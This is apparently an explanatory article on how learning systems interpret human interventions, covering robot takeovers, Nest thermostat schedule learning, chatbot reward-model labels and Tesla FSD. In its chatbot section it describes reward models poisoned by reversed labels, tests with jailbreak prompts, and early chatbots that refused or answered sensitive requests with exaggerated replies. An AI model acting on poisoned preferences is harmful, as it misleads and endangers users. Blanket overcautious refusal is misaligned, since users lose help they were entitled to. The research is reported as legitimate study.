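Q-OIL instead gives a bonus to the steps that the person controls and does not penalize the robot's earlier steps. It also rewards completing the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning would spread the bonus back to the states before the takeover, making the robot's failures look attractive. Q-OIL therefore keeps two sets of value estimates, and the set used to estimate future rewards excludes the bonus. On a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL completed 50% of attempts, while the best competing method completed none.

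The bakery robot would have less reason to avoid the oven under Q-OIL, but more reason to copy the inspector's test movements. Teegavarapu and colleagues expect the bonus's influence to fade as the robot improves and people stop intervening. But a daily inspection continues however good the robot becomes, so that influence would never fade completely.

Two other papers from the same month draw more information from each takeover. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections from the 120 people who had supervised a robot arm in pick-and-place trials. One version of its method assumes that the value of the robot's behaviour fell at every step before a takeover. At its best setting, this version predicted the time until a correction with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for a version that compared the correction,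 moment by moment, with the robot's plan. Shuffling the estimated values made predictions worse for five of the six models, so the order of events mattered. If a person took over for an inspection, the version that assumes a steady decline would lower the value of the robot's whole approach to the oven, whereas RLIF would penalise a single step.

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator wears a headset that shows the robot's next movements in the room before the robot makes them. She can take over when a plan looks wrong and let go when a new one looks right. While she holds the controls, the software treats the plans on display as rejected and trains the robot to prefer what she does instead. It treats the last plan before she lets go as accepted. Average success rose from 44.0% with HG-DAgger to 70.3% with this method for one type of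 robot policy, and from 57.8% to 76.9% for another.

A takeover is more plausibly a judgement of the robot's plan when the inspector can see that plan. But the robot makes a new plan every half second, so an inspector who held the controls for two minutes would appear to reject about 240 plans in a row.

### How large robot models use takeovers

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These models usually learn from takeovers as examples instead of being penalized for them. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes one such method. People label each attempt with its outcome, and these labels determine the reward. A second network estimates how long the robot will take to finish the task. The main model then uses human demonstrations,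 the robot's own attempts and human corrections to learn which actions did better than expected. A robot trained this way made espresso for 13 hours straight.

This method doesn't penalize the robot for an inspection itself. An inspection that delayed or spoiled the attempt could still make the robot's earlier actions look bad, much as the rain did in the warehouse. The inspector's movements could also enter the training data as corrections.

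Later methods differ in how far they trust the person. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), the person's actions replace the robot's in the training record. *ROVE* (2026) warns that robots trained to imitate takeovers can pick up hesitant or mistaken movements, and uses learned value estimates to favour better movements. *BEE* (2026) predicts how a person would correct each proposed action and keeps the robot close to that correction where people are consistent. This is a sensible way to handle unsteady movements, but an inspector who follows a checklist may make the same movement every time, and *BEE* could then hold the robot more tightly to the inspection routine than to its owner's varied corrections.

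### Recording why people took over

Some robot datasets include the reasons for human takeovers. In *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the person who takes over also describes the cause in their own words and assigns the correction to a type. One description was that the robot should keep a mug upright when placing it on a plate. The software uses the description and the recorded movements to write a rule about what to avoid and when. With five to eight corrections per task, average progress on real tasks rose to 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

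This is close to a full reason label, but it covers only the robot's failures. The software sets each rule's threshold so that the rule detects every recorded takeover of that type. If someone entered an inspection as a correction, the software would search for a fault in the robot's behaviour just before the inspection.

In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) logged 2,823 takeover attempts on a simulated arm and sorted the failures behind them into seven types, such as dropped objects and missed grasps. Software chose the moment of each takeover at random from the period in which an annotator had located the failure, so the exact timing is procedural, although every takeover follows from a real mistake. Li and colleagues compare their data with nine other resources, including one with 10,684 intervention segments from real robots. The comparison covers who operated the robots and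 whether failed attempts stayed in the data, but not whether anyone recorded why people took over.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends recording both the trigger and the purpose of each takeover. It notes that pulling a robot back to protect something teaches it a different lesson from showing it how to finish the job. Researchers have asked drivers why they took over, but no public robot dataset appears to label which takeovers were accidental or made for inspection or maintenance.

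Imperfect labels could still help the bakery robot. Suppose the software removes the penalty from every takeover that staff label as an inspection. The oven becomes the better choice again once staff label more than 70% of the inspections there, because the remaining penalties then fall below the counter's 5%. But even if staff label every inspection correctly, the robot will choose the counter if they also dismiss more than 60% of the objections at the counter as routine.

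## A learning thermostat that remembered one-off adjustments

Unlike bakery staff who take over from a robot, families can't be ordered to explain why they turned the heating down. In October 2011, Nest Labs released a thermostat that learned from such changes without an explanation. It cost $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40, and it was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Its Auto-Schedule feature turned the temperatures people chose by hand into a weekly schedule.

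Each manual change is an intervention because it overrides the temperature the thermostat was keeping. Auto-Schedule treated the change as evidence of the temperature the household would want at that hour on other days.

### From a turn of the dial to a schedule

Nest did not publish its algorithm, but its engineers applied for a patent on schedule learning in October 2012. *Energy efficiency promoting schedule learning algorithms for intelligent thermostat* (Matsuoka, Astier and colleagues, 2016) describes several possible versions, but the thermostats in people's homes may not have used any of them exactly.

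In one winter example, the thermostat is initially set to 62°F all day. Someone turns it up to 72°F at 7:15 a.m., and after two hours it drops back to 62°F. That evening the person chooses 68°F at 5:20, which also lapses after two hours, and then 69°F at 7:45. The next day's schedule is 72°F from 7:15 to 9:15 a.m. and 69°F from 5:20 to 9:45 p.m. The changes lapse on purpose, because a chilly starting temperature and short-lived changes lead people to adjust the dial more often, which gives the thermostat more to learn from.

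The patent also has rules for ignoring some changes. If two changes come within an hour of each other, only the later one counts. If someone cancels a change after about 20 minutes, the thermostat treats it as a mistake. Once a schedule is running, similar changes on three days in a row lead to a new schedule or a suggestion. "Similar" can mean within five degrees and 60 minutes of each other.

These rules treat a change as a mistake if someone soon reverses it. They would filter out an accidental adjustment, but not one made by a guest who finds the house too hot and wants it cooler all evening.

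### Nineteen households

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had bought a Nest. In ten of the households, one person also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it.

Yang and Newman recruited participants by email and social media, and partly by contacting people who had posted about their Nest. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men. The researchers tried to find more women who had bought or managed the device, but had little success. Participants tended to be affluent and good with technology, and many worked in software. The study's counts therefore describe keen early buyers and can't be used as failure rates for the product.

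They write that more than half of the participants thought the thermostat remembered their settings well enough. But they name only nine people in this group, compared with eight who found the learning worked badly. Many of the nine kept regular hours or rarely varied the temperature. For them, one day's changes were a good guide to the next day's, so the assumption built into the thermostat was seldom wrong.

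One man was happy with his Nest thermostat in February 2012 but was thinking of uninstalling it by August. When his pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, came to visit, the family turned the temperature down for her, and the thermostat began repeating the cooler setting every day. "It makes assumptions, and I don't like the assumptions," he told the researchers, adding that he couldn't train it to make different ones.

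Another owner spent his first week constantly turning the dial because it was fun. The resulting schedule was "all over the map", so he erased it and started again with no more than three changes a day. After nine months with the device, he reported that it had stopped learning when he deleted the temporary changes it had memorised. By then he had entered everything on the schedule himself. He didn't know what had happened and thought it was probably his fault.

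Owners also had trouble working out what they had taught the device. One suspected that his thermostat had stopped using its energy-saving mode for empty homes because his family had told it "we're still here" too many times when it switched to that mode by mistake. Months later he decided instead that the thermostat was in a bad place to detect movement.

### Temporary is not the same as procedural

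The man who played with the dial was mostly making procedural interventions. He changed the setting because he had a new gadget, and the changes contained little information about how warm he liked his house, so a learner should have ignored them.

The daughter's case is different because the house was too hot for her. The family's intervention was therefore evaluative, and the thermostat was right to treat it as an expression of preference, but it was wrong about how long the preference would last. Dismissing the change as noise would have been a different mistake, because she would still have wanted a cool house on the second evening of her visit. Ideally, the thermostat would have kept the house cool until she left, returned to the old schedule, and perhaps cooled the house again on her next visit.

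A temporary change, unlike a procedural one, should teach the learner a conditional preference, such as one that applies "when she is here". Here the condition was hidden from the schedule learner, which had no information about guests. Yang and Newman list other things it didn't take into account, including who was at home, what they were doing and the weather outside. They accept that sensors could supply much of this information, but argue that gaps would remain because some events are too rare to form a pattern.

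A turn of the dial also doesn't show how long the person wants the new temperature. One participant called the thermostat "arrogant" because it would not stay at the 75°F chosen for that evening, but for the daughter's family, a change lasted too long.

Some lasting preferences belong to only one member of the household. One father entered his schedule by hand because he thought his family chose needlessly high or low temperatures, and he didn't want the thermostat to learn from their changes. Those changes also expressed preferences, and recording the reasons for them would not have settled whose preference should count.

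### Exception flagging

Yang and Newman propose a remedy they call exception flagging. The thermostat would keep learning from ordinary changes without asking anything, and people would mark the few it should not learn from. This takes households much less effort than a special training period or regular schedule reviews. It also suits a device that people would rather not think about. A compulsory menu of reasons, like the one Tesla has used to ask drivers why they took over, would be hard to justify every time someone felt cold.

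Yang and Newman think a flag would be simple to build, but they doubt that people could always tell, when turning the dial, that a change was an exception. People might recognise exceptions more easily afterwards, but designers would then have to decide when and how to ask them to review old changes. The researchers leave this to further research.

Their next study gives reason to doubt the retrospective version. In *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014), Yang, Newman and Forlizzi interviewed 15 people from nine of the same households, 12 to 21 months after they installed the thermostat. In the early months, several owners had watched their schedules closely. One noticed that the thermostat had copied a 75°F setting he made at 4:30 on a Wednesday to the other four weekdays. By the follow-up, many couldn't remember when they had last looked at their schedules. In four of the nine households,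 people were surprised to learn what their thermostat was doing. One couple believed that the thermostat sensed their needs and adjusted itself, but one of their two thermostats had no schedule.

A simple flag would prevent both the visit and the playing from affecting the schedule. It would not help the thermostat prepare for the daughter's next visit, because the flag would not record that she was the reason for the adjustment.

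### How later models decide what to remember

In 2014 the company redesigned the feature to give more weight to people's changes. According to Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), the new algorithm treated every interaction as evidence of the temperature the person preferred at that time and on that day of the week. It also treated a lack of interaction as a sign of satisfaction. The algorithm therefore interpreted even procedural adjustments as preferences.

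Nest Labs tested the redesign for six weeks in late summer. It told all the participants that they were getting a new version but gave half the old one. People with the new version adjusted the temperature an average of 30.7 times, compared with 33.3 for the others, and edited their schedules 1.16 times, compared with 1.69. In a survey afterwards, 46% of those with the new version preferred the trial version to their previous one, compared with 36% of those who had unknowingly kept the old version. The placebo group makes this better evidence than customer reviews, but Nest Labs gave neither the number of participants nor any measure of statistical uncertainty. Fewer edits suggest that the schedules contained fewer unwanted entries, but the trial didn't measure how many of those entries came from one-off changes.

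The company recognised that changes made with Auto-Schedule on can mislead, because they may be reactions to the learned schedule. For its simulations, it therefore used records from households that had turned the feature off soon after installation.

Google, which now makes the Nest, has since published the rules for the third-generation model and earlier ones. Under the rules in Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, the thermostat learns from every change at first, but after about a week it needs at least two similar changes:

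| Similar changes on | Days that get the new setting |
|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | Monday to Friday |
| Two Mondays in a row | Every Monday |
| Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday |
| Friday and Saturday | All seven days |

This works well against isolated exceptions. Suppose a household makes a one-off change at about the same hour on a random 5% of days, or about 18 times a year. A thermostat that learned from each change would remember all 18. Two of them would form one of the patterns in the table fewer than twice a year on average.

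But people tend to make changes for guests, illnesses and heatwaves on several days in a row. A visitor who wants a cooler bedroom on Friday and Saturday could change the schedule for the whole week. The thermostat also restarts its first week of learning when the household first switches from heating to cooling, and during that week one evening's adjustment for a guest is enough to change the schedule.

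Exception flags would help less with long visits than with short ones. If a family flagged half of its guest-related changes at random, the chance of two unflagged changes in a row would be 25% for a two-day visit and 73% for a seven-day visit.

The rules may also partly explain the case of the owner whose thermostat stopped learning. Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule* says that Auto-Schedule does not change entries that people have made in the schedule themselves. If the 2012 software worked the same way, it would have had little to change in the schedule he made by hand, although this doesn't explain why the learning stopped in the first place.

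The fourth-generation model, which ACHR News' *Latest Nest Learning Thermostat Has New AI Features* (2024) dates to August 2024, gives people more control. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the thermostat can be set to update the schedule by itself, suggest each update for the owner to accept or reject, or leave the schedule alone. It also displays a message when it is learning from a change, so someone who has just turned the dial for a guest has some warning.

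The new model also has a "hold" function, which keeps a chosen temperature for up to 24 hours. Google's *Hold the temperature on your thermostat* lists having visitors as one reason to use it. A hold is the closest these thermostats come to letting someone mark an adjustment as an exception, because it specifies how long the change should last, which a turn of the dial does not. Google does not specify whether the thermostat excludes held temperatures from its learning, and somebody would have to renew the hold every day for a guest who stays a week.

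### When the energy company changes the temperature

Some changes come from outside the household. In a programme called Rush Hour Rewards, energy companies pay customers for permission to adjust their thermostats when demand is high, typically by up to 4°F for three or four hours, according to Google's *Nest Thermostat Temperature Adjustment Features*. This is a procedural intervention, because the company is responding to demand on the grid rather than expressing a preference about the family's schedule.

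A Rush Hour Rewards adjustment is also labeled with its reason. Google's *How Nest thermostats work with Rush Hour Rewards* explains that the thermostat announces the event in advance, displays a gold symbol while it lasts and marks it in the energy history the next day. The regular schedule resumes when the event ends.

The household can end the event by changing the temperature, and this second override is harder to interpret. Suppose a thermostat normally keeps a house at 76°F in the afternoon, and an event lets the house warm to 80°F. Someone comes home hot and turns the dial down to 73°F. They are objecting to the event, not to the usual 76°F. If this happened on two weekdays in a row and the thermostat applied the two-change rule, it would cool the house to 73°F every weekday. Google does not specify whether such changes count, but the thermostat could easily exclude them because it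 has a record that an event was running.

### Asking before changing the schedule

No published trial appears to compare the automatic and suggestion settings on the newest Nest. The closest evidence is a 12-week field study of ThermoCoach, a research system that tracked when people were at home and emailed them three possible schedules with estimated savings. The system changed nothing until they chose one. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) reports that homes with ThermoCoach used 12.4% less energy than homes with Nest's automatic features and 4.7% less than homes where people programmed the thermostat themselves.

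ThermoCoach learned from occupancy sensors instead of overrides and aimed to save energy, so it is an imperfect test of asking first. But the interviews show what people can add when a system asks. Eight of the 13 homes adopted a recommended schedule, and four edited theirs before activating it, in one case to suit a fish tank. Another owner found the suggested daytime temperature of 87°F far too high for her rabbits. The sensors had no information about the fish tank or the rabbits. Asking also takes up people's attention. One participant didn't remember the email, and another said she rarely had half an hour to set a new schedule.

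A participant whom the researchers call Liz accepted a schedule and thought it worked well. At her last interview, she discovered that it included a setting of 83°F. She remembered seeing that number on the thermostat several times and turning the temperature down each time, without thinking to check the schedule. ThermoCoach had asked for her approval once and did not respond to her later overrides, so it missed a lasting objection. Liz suggested that it email people who keep overriding its recommendations and offer them a new schedule. Under the two-change rule, an older Nest could have detected her objection after two days.

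## Red-team choices and rule-following labels in chatbot training data

People paid to compare chatbot answers follow instructions, so their choices can reflect the instructions as much as the answers. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, described data in 2022 in which workers chose the more harmful answer about 44,000 times because the company had asked them to, even though it wanted the chatbot to give the other answer.

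### From pairs of answers to a reward model

A reward model for a chatbot is usually a language model that engineers have altered to output a single number instead of text. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the one that a person chose. Engineers adjust the model to reduce a quantity called the loss, which Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, write as

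loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the two-option Boltzmann model. If the chosen answer scores two points more than the rejected one, the model gives the person's choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points less, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. After this training, the chatbot practises writing answers, with the score as its reward.

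The engineers decide which answer counts as better when they mark one as "chosen". Nothing in the formula depends on which answer is better, so swapping every label gives the same scores with the signs reversed.

### Asked for the worse answer

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two sets of comparisons through similar interfaces. For the helpfulness set, workers asked a chatbot for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. For the harmlessness, or red-team, set, they tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. In both cases, the conversation continued from the answer they picked. The first and largest batch of red-team data had 42,000 comparisons, alongside 44,000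 for helpfulness.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper, describes the red-teaming in more detail. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on chatbots of three sizes. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Before each attack, the worker wrote a short description of the plan. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. Afterwards, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4, so a high rating meant the chatbot had behaved badly. The researchers let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

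The researchers showed two answers at each turn to give the worker twice as many chances to catch the chatbot misbehaving and to produce pairs for training a reward model. They trained that model on comparisons from attacks on their largest chatbot when it was given a safety prompt. Workers had been asked to pick the more harmful answer, so the researchers reversed each choice to train the model to predict which answer the worker found *less* harmful.

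These choices were procedural, because the workers made them to carry out a test. But unlike the accountant's audit freeze, each choice also recorded a judgement of the answers. A learner that discarded the choices as routine would have lost 44,000 judgements about harm. If it had instead treated them as ordinary preferences, it would have learned the opposite of what the workers thought.

Puri and Prakash's experiment suggests how much damage the second error could do. They further trained two finished reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or money, with the harmful answer marked as chosen. Before this, one of the models never scored the harmful answer higher in 799 test pairs. Afterwards it did so in 86% to 97% of the pairs from the seven areas of advice it had not been trained on, depending on the training set. When they instead trained it to score the politer of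 two sound medical answers higher, it favored the harmful answer in only 9.5% of test pairs.

An ordinary quality check might have missed the problem. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the overall score fell from 83.8 to about 79, though the safety score fell by up to 11 points. The reversal spread less to open-ended questions, such as what someone would do as ruler of the world. Across eight of these questions, the model preferred harm in 17% or 37% of pairs.

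Puri and Prakash trained only on reversed pairs, whereas Anthropic's red-team data would have been mixed with helpfulness data. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both may first classify the type of conversation, then score it accordingly. With unreversed labels, such a model might have rewarded helpful answers in ordinary conversations but harmful answers when someone tried to provoke them.

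Something similar happened by accident at OpenAI, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) recounts. Researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text. A bug then flipped the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write only such text, even when the opening was innocent. A flipped reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for departing from the model's original way of writing, so the text stayed fluent.

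### What reversing the labels could not fix

The researchers could reverse a label later, but they couldn't change the conversation that followed from the worker's choice. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being harmful. A worker who always picks the worse of two answers picks a harmful one 19% of the time, while a worker who always picks the better one does so 1% of the time. If those chances stay the same over four turns, 57% of the first worker's conversations contain a harmful answer that she picked, compared with 4% of the second worker's. The first worker's later comparisons therefore often start from a conversation that already contains a harmful answer.

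Bai and colleagues believe that this made it harder to train a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless. Earlier in the project, many of their chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. During one chatbot's training, its answers to red-team prompts scored near the top of the range of the harmlessness comparisons, while its answers to ordinary requests scored well within the range of the helpfulness comparisons. They concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough.

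Their explanation is that a flat refusal is enough for a very good harmlessness score and is easier to learn than being useful. They would have preferred a chatbot that acts as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. But workers had always steered towards the worse answer, so the chatbot could learn what to avoid, but beyond the first turn it had few examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request to learn from.

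They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training. They advise later projects to have workers choose the answer that moves the conversation in the better direction, even while trying to provoke a bad one. But in early versions of the task that asked for the least harmful answer, some workers made mistakes because they found it confusing to attack the chatbot and reward its good behaviour at the same time. If a tenth of the workers' choices follow the wrong instruction, a tenth of the labels are wrong, and nobody can tell which ones.

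The evidence that the direction of the choices worsened the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is only suggestive, because Bai and colleagues did not compare their data with a set in which the choices ran the other way. The two goals would conflict to some extent anyway, since the most helpful answer to a would-be bank robber is a harmful one. Reward models trained on only the helpfulness data or only the harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other set. Larger models handled the mixture better. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model and by 1.5% for their largest.

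### When raters apply a rule

The red-team instruction was easy to undo because it reversed every choice, whereas a written guideline changes only some choices. Suppose a company requires its chatbot to add a warning to every answer about medicines. A rater who finds the warning tiresome will still choose the answer that includes it. Her label correctly reflects the rule, which may be what the company wants. But the label becomes misleading if someone uses it as evidence of what users like, or to train a chatbot for pharmacists.

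Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive labelling, which asks people for their own views, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply one view set out in guidelines. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and all three labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Group | Question | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
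|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The control group disagreed as much as the people who gave their own opinions, and mostly about the same posts. People therefore relied on their own views even when asked about "criteria", until they had detailed guidelines.

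The high agreement in the second group shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but it doesn't show that they agree with the rule. Each person worked under only one set of instructions, so the experiment can't show how often people's labels under the rule differed from their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind of labelling superior, but they warn that leaving the choice open produces data that capture neither the range of people's views nor any one policy.

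Companies might try to keep raters' opinions out of the labels by asking only about facts and having software apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with invented rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. One group reported whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if any feature was present. Another group saw the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition.

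The two methods should logically give the same result, but the factual questions produced more violations. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The share of items on which the two groups' verdicts differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. The gap arose partly because people who knew they were judging a violation were less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. Telling the first group the purpose of the questions, such as that the meals should be healthy and wholesome, did not remove the gap.

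Models trained on the factual labels reproduced this harshness. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested them against people's direct verdicts, the models wrongly found more violations and lost as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of the labels had been corrupted. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone.

They also point out that even Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive group was answering a factual question, whether a post fits a definition, rather than judging whether someone had broken a rule. Neither group in their own study said whether they personally minded the sugar or the dog. A label can therefore record at least three things: whether a feature is present, whether the item breaks the rule, and whether the rater objects to it.

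### Guidelines in recent training data

Recent "preference" datasets differ in whether raters must apply set criteria or only their own opinions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) instructed its raters to penalise answers in the wrong language and, for programming tasks, to check that the code had enough comments and followed established style. A programmer who likes her code without comments would have to mark down the version she preferred. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead told its 3,603 raters in five countries to rely solely on their own opinions, and notes that an external rubric is often the norm for such data.

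Combining collections like these creates pairs with contradictory labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes early experiments in which mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to pick up irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Writing down the preference each pair was supposed to reflect improved the labels that language models produced and let the developers avoid conflicting pairs. Such a specification is a kind of reason label, although the developers generated it before the labelling rather than asking raters for it afterwards.

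Checking whether raters are consistent would not identify the rule-followers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to pairs of very similar material. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs in one dataset and 36% in another. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Removing the least consistent raters from one dataset changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but it is not yet known whether this would produce a better reward model.

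Ghafouri and colleagues treat stable answers as a mark of genuine preference, but they acknowledge that consistency checks miss people who consistently apply a criterion other than the intended one. A rater who carefully follows a guideline would probably pass all these checks, so her labels would look more like genuine preferences than those of someone whose honest opinion changes from day to day.

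### What a reward model does with mixed labels

When the reason for a choice is missing from the data, it is hidden context, and the reward model has to give each answer one score whatever the reason was. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved which score it settles on. At the lowest loss, the scores satisfy a simple condition for every answer a:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(people choose a over b), with both sums running over every other answer b.

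The total of an answer's predicted wins has to equal the total of its actual wins. It follows that the model ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited data in which each pair is equally likely to appear. (In practice engineers also add a small penalty on large scores, which does not affect the ranking.)

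The medicine rule shows what this can do. Suppose raters choose between a short answer with a warning, a long answer with a warning and a short answer without one. Left to themselves, they like the short answer without a warning best and the long one least. Under the rule, they put the short answer with a warning first and the one without a warning last. If 40% of the labels follow the rule and the rest follow the raters' own taste, the win rates are:

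| Answer | Against short, with warning | Against long, with warning | Against short, no warning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with warning | – | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Short, no warning | 60% | 60% | – | 60% |
| Long, with warning | 0% | – | 40% | 20% |

The answer without a warning beats each of the others 60% of the time, yet the reward model ranks the short answer with a warning first, because that answer always beats the long one, which nobody ranks first. With scores fitted to these numbers, the model predicts that people will choose the warning over no warning 58% of the time, when they actually do so 40% of the time. The rule determines the winner once it governs more than a third of the labels.

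Some unseen causes leave the ranking unchanged. If raters click at random on a tenth of the pairs, every win rate moves a tenth of the way towards 50% and the order stays the same. Accidental clicks therefore do little harm if they are spread evenly, like the spot checks on the bakery robot. A rule about warnings can change the order because it affects some answers more than others.

Average win rates also don't reflect how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants. Most of the applicants come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore gives information about the grant a low score, although it matters a lot to the few who need it. The researchers prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the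 average benefit from comparisons alone. This limit is similar to the one on inferring preferences from behaviour.

### Detecting hidden context

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler of two versions, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the loss for a choice of a over b is

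−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people consistently choose one answer over another, the model can fit this with a large difference in means. If they contradict one another about an answer, it does better by giving that answer a wide spread. The second version, called categorical, divides the scale into steps and gives a probability to each. More data does not make the spread disappear, because it represents disagreement between circumstances and not a shortage of examples.

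A single number summarises how much of the variation in scores the visible text explains:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers).

At 1, the text explains everything. Lower values suggest that something outside the text affected the choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's data, in which the red-team choices had already been reversed. With the first version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. With the second, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, r² was lower for the combined data than for either task alone, although the models were not told which task a pair came from.

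They then tested whether the mixture made chatbots easier to trick. For a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot, they compared the score of a safe answer with that of a harmful one. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with people about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful. The "cautious" models in the table judge an answer by the bottom 1% of its range instead of its average:

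| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

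Estimating a range of scores did not help by itself. Judged by their average scores, the new models preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did. The benefit came from judging answers cautiously, by the low end of their range. A harmful answer to a jailbreak scored well on helpfulness but badly on harmlessness, so its range was wide and its low end was very low. The cautious models were about two points less accurate on helpfulness than the ordinary model trained on both sets.

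The method cannot identify why an answer has a wide range. Raters could have had different tasks, followed different guidelines, disagreed about values or made mistakes on difficult answers. The r² value is also hard to interpret alone. One version gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data and the other gave 0.53 for the mixture, so a developer needs a cleaner dataset for comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that people read the answers with the widest ranges and work out the cause.

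The method also misses a procedure that affects every label in the same way. If nobody had reversed the red-team choices, the best-fitting means for the harmlessness data alone would have changed sign, but the spreads and the r² of 0.77 would have stayed the same. If every rater had followed the medicine rule, the labels would have agreed and the model would have had no disagreement to detect.

Caution is also a blunt remedy. In the medicine example, a cautious model would probably give a lower score to the answer that lacks a warning, because the labels for that answer conflict. This would suit a company that wants its rule enforced, but not one trying to find out what its users like. If the data recorded which task or guideline each rater was following, developers could train separate reward models and decide openly how to combine them. The record would still not show when raters interpreted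 the same instruction differently, because they may not know they are doing so.

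## Tesla drivers asked why they took over

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and follows a route while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Since late April 2026, Tesla has asked drivers to pick a reason from a menu each time they take over. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'* reports nearly half a million subscribers, so the company can collect many reason labels. But within days of introducing the menu, Tesla removed the only option for takeovers unrelated to the car's driving.

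### One takeover, seven possible causes

Suppose a driver takes over from FSD as her car turns a corner near home. The takeover is evaluative if she did it because a child ran out between parked cars, the car took the corner too fast for her comfort, or it turned into the wrong street, though in the last case she objects to the route rather than the driving. It is procedural if she took over because she has arrived and wants to back into the garage herself, because she always drives the last stretch, or because the residents' association bans automated driving on its private road. It is also procedural if she knocked the wheel while reaching for her coffee.

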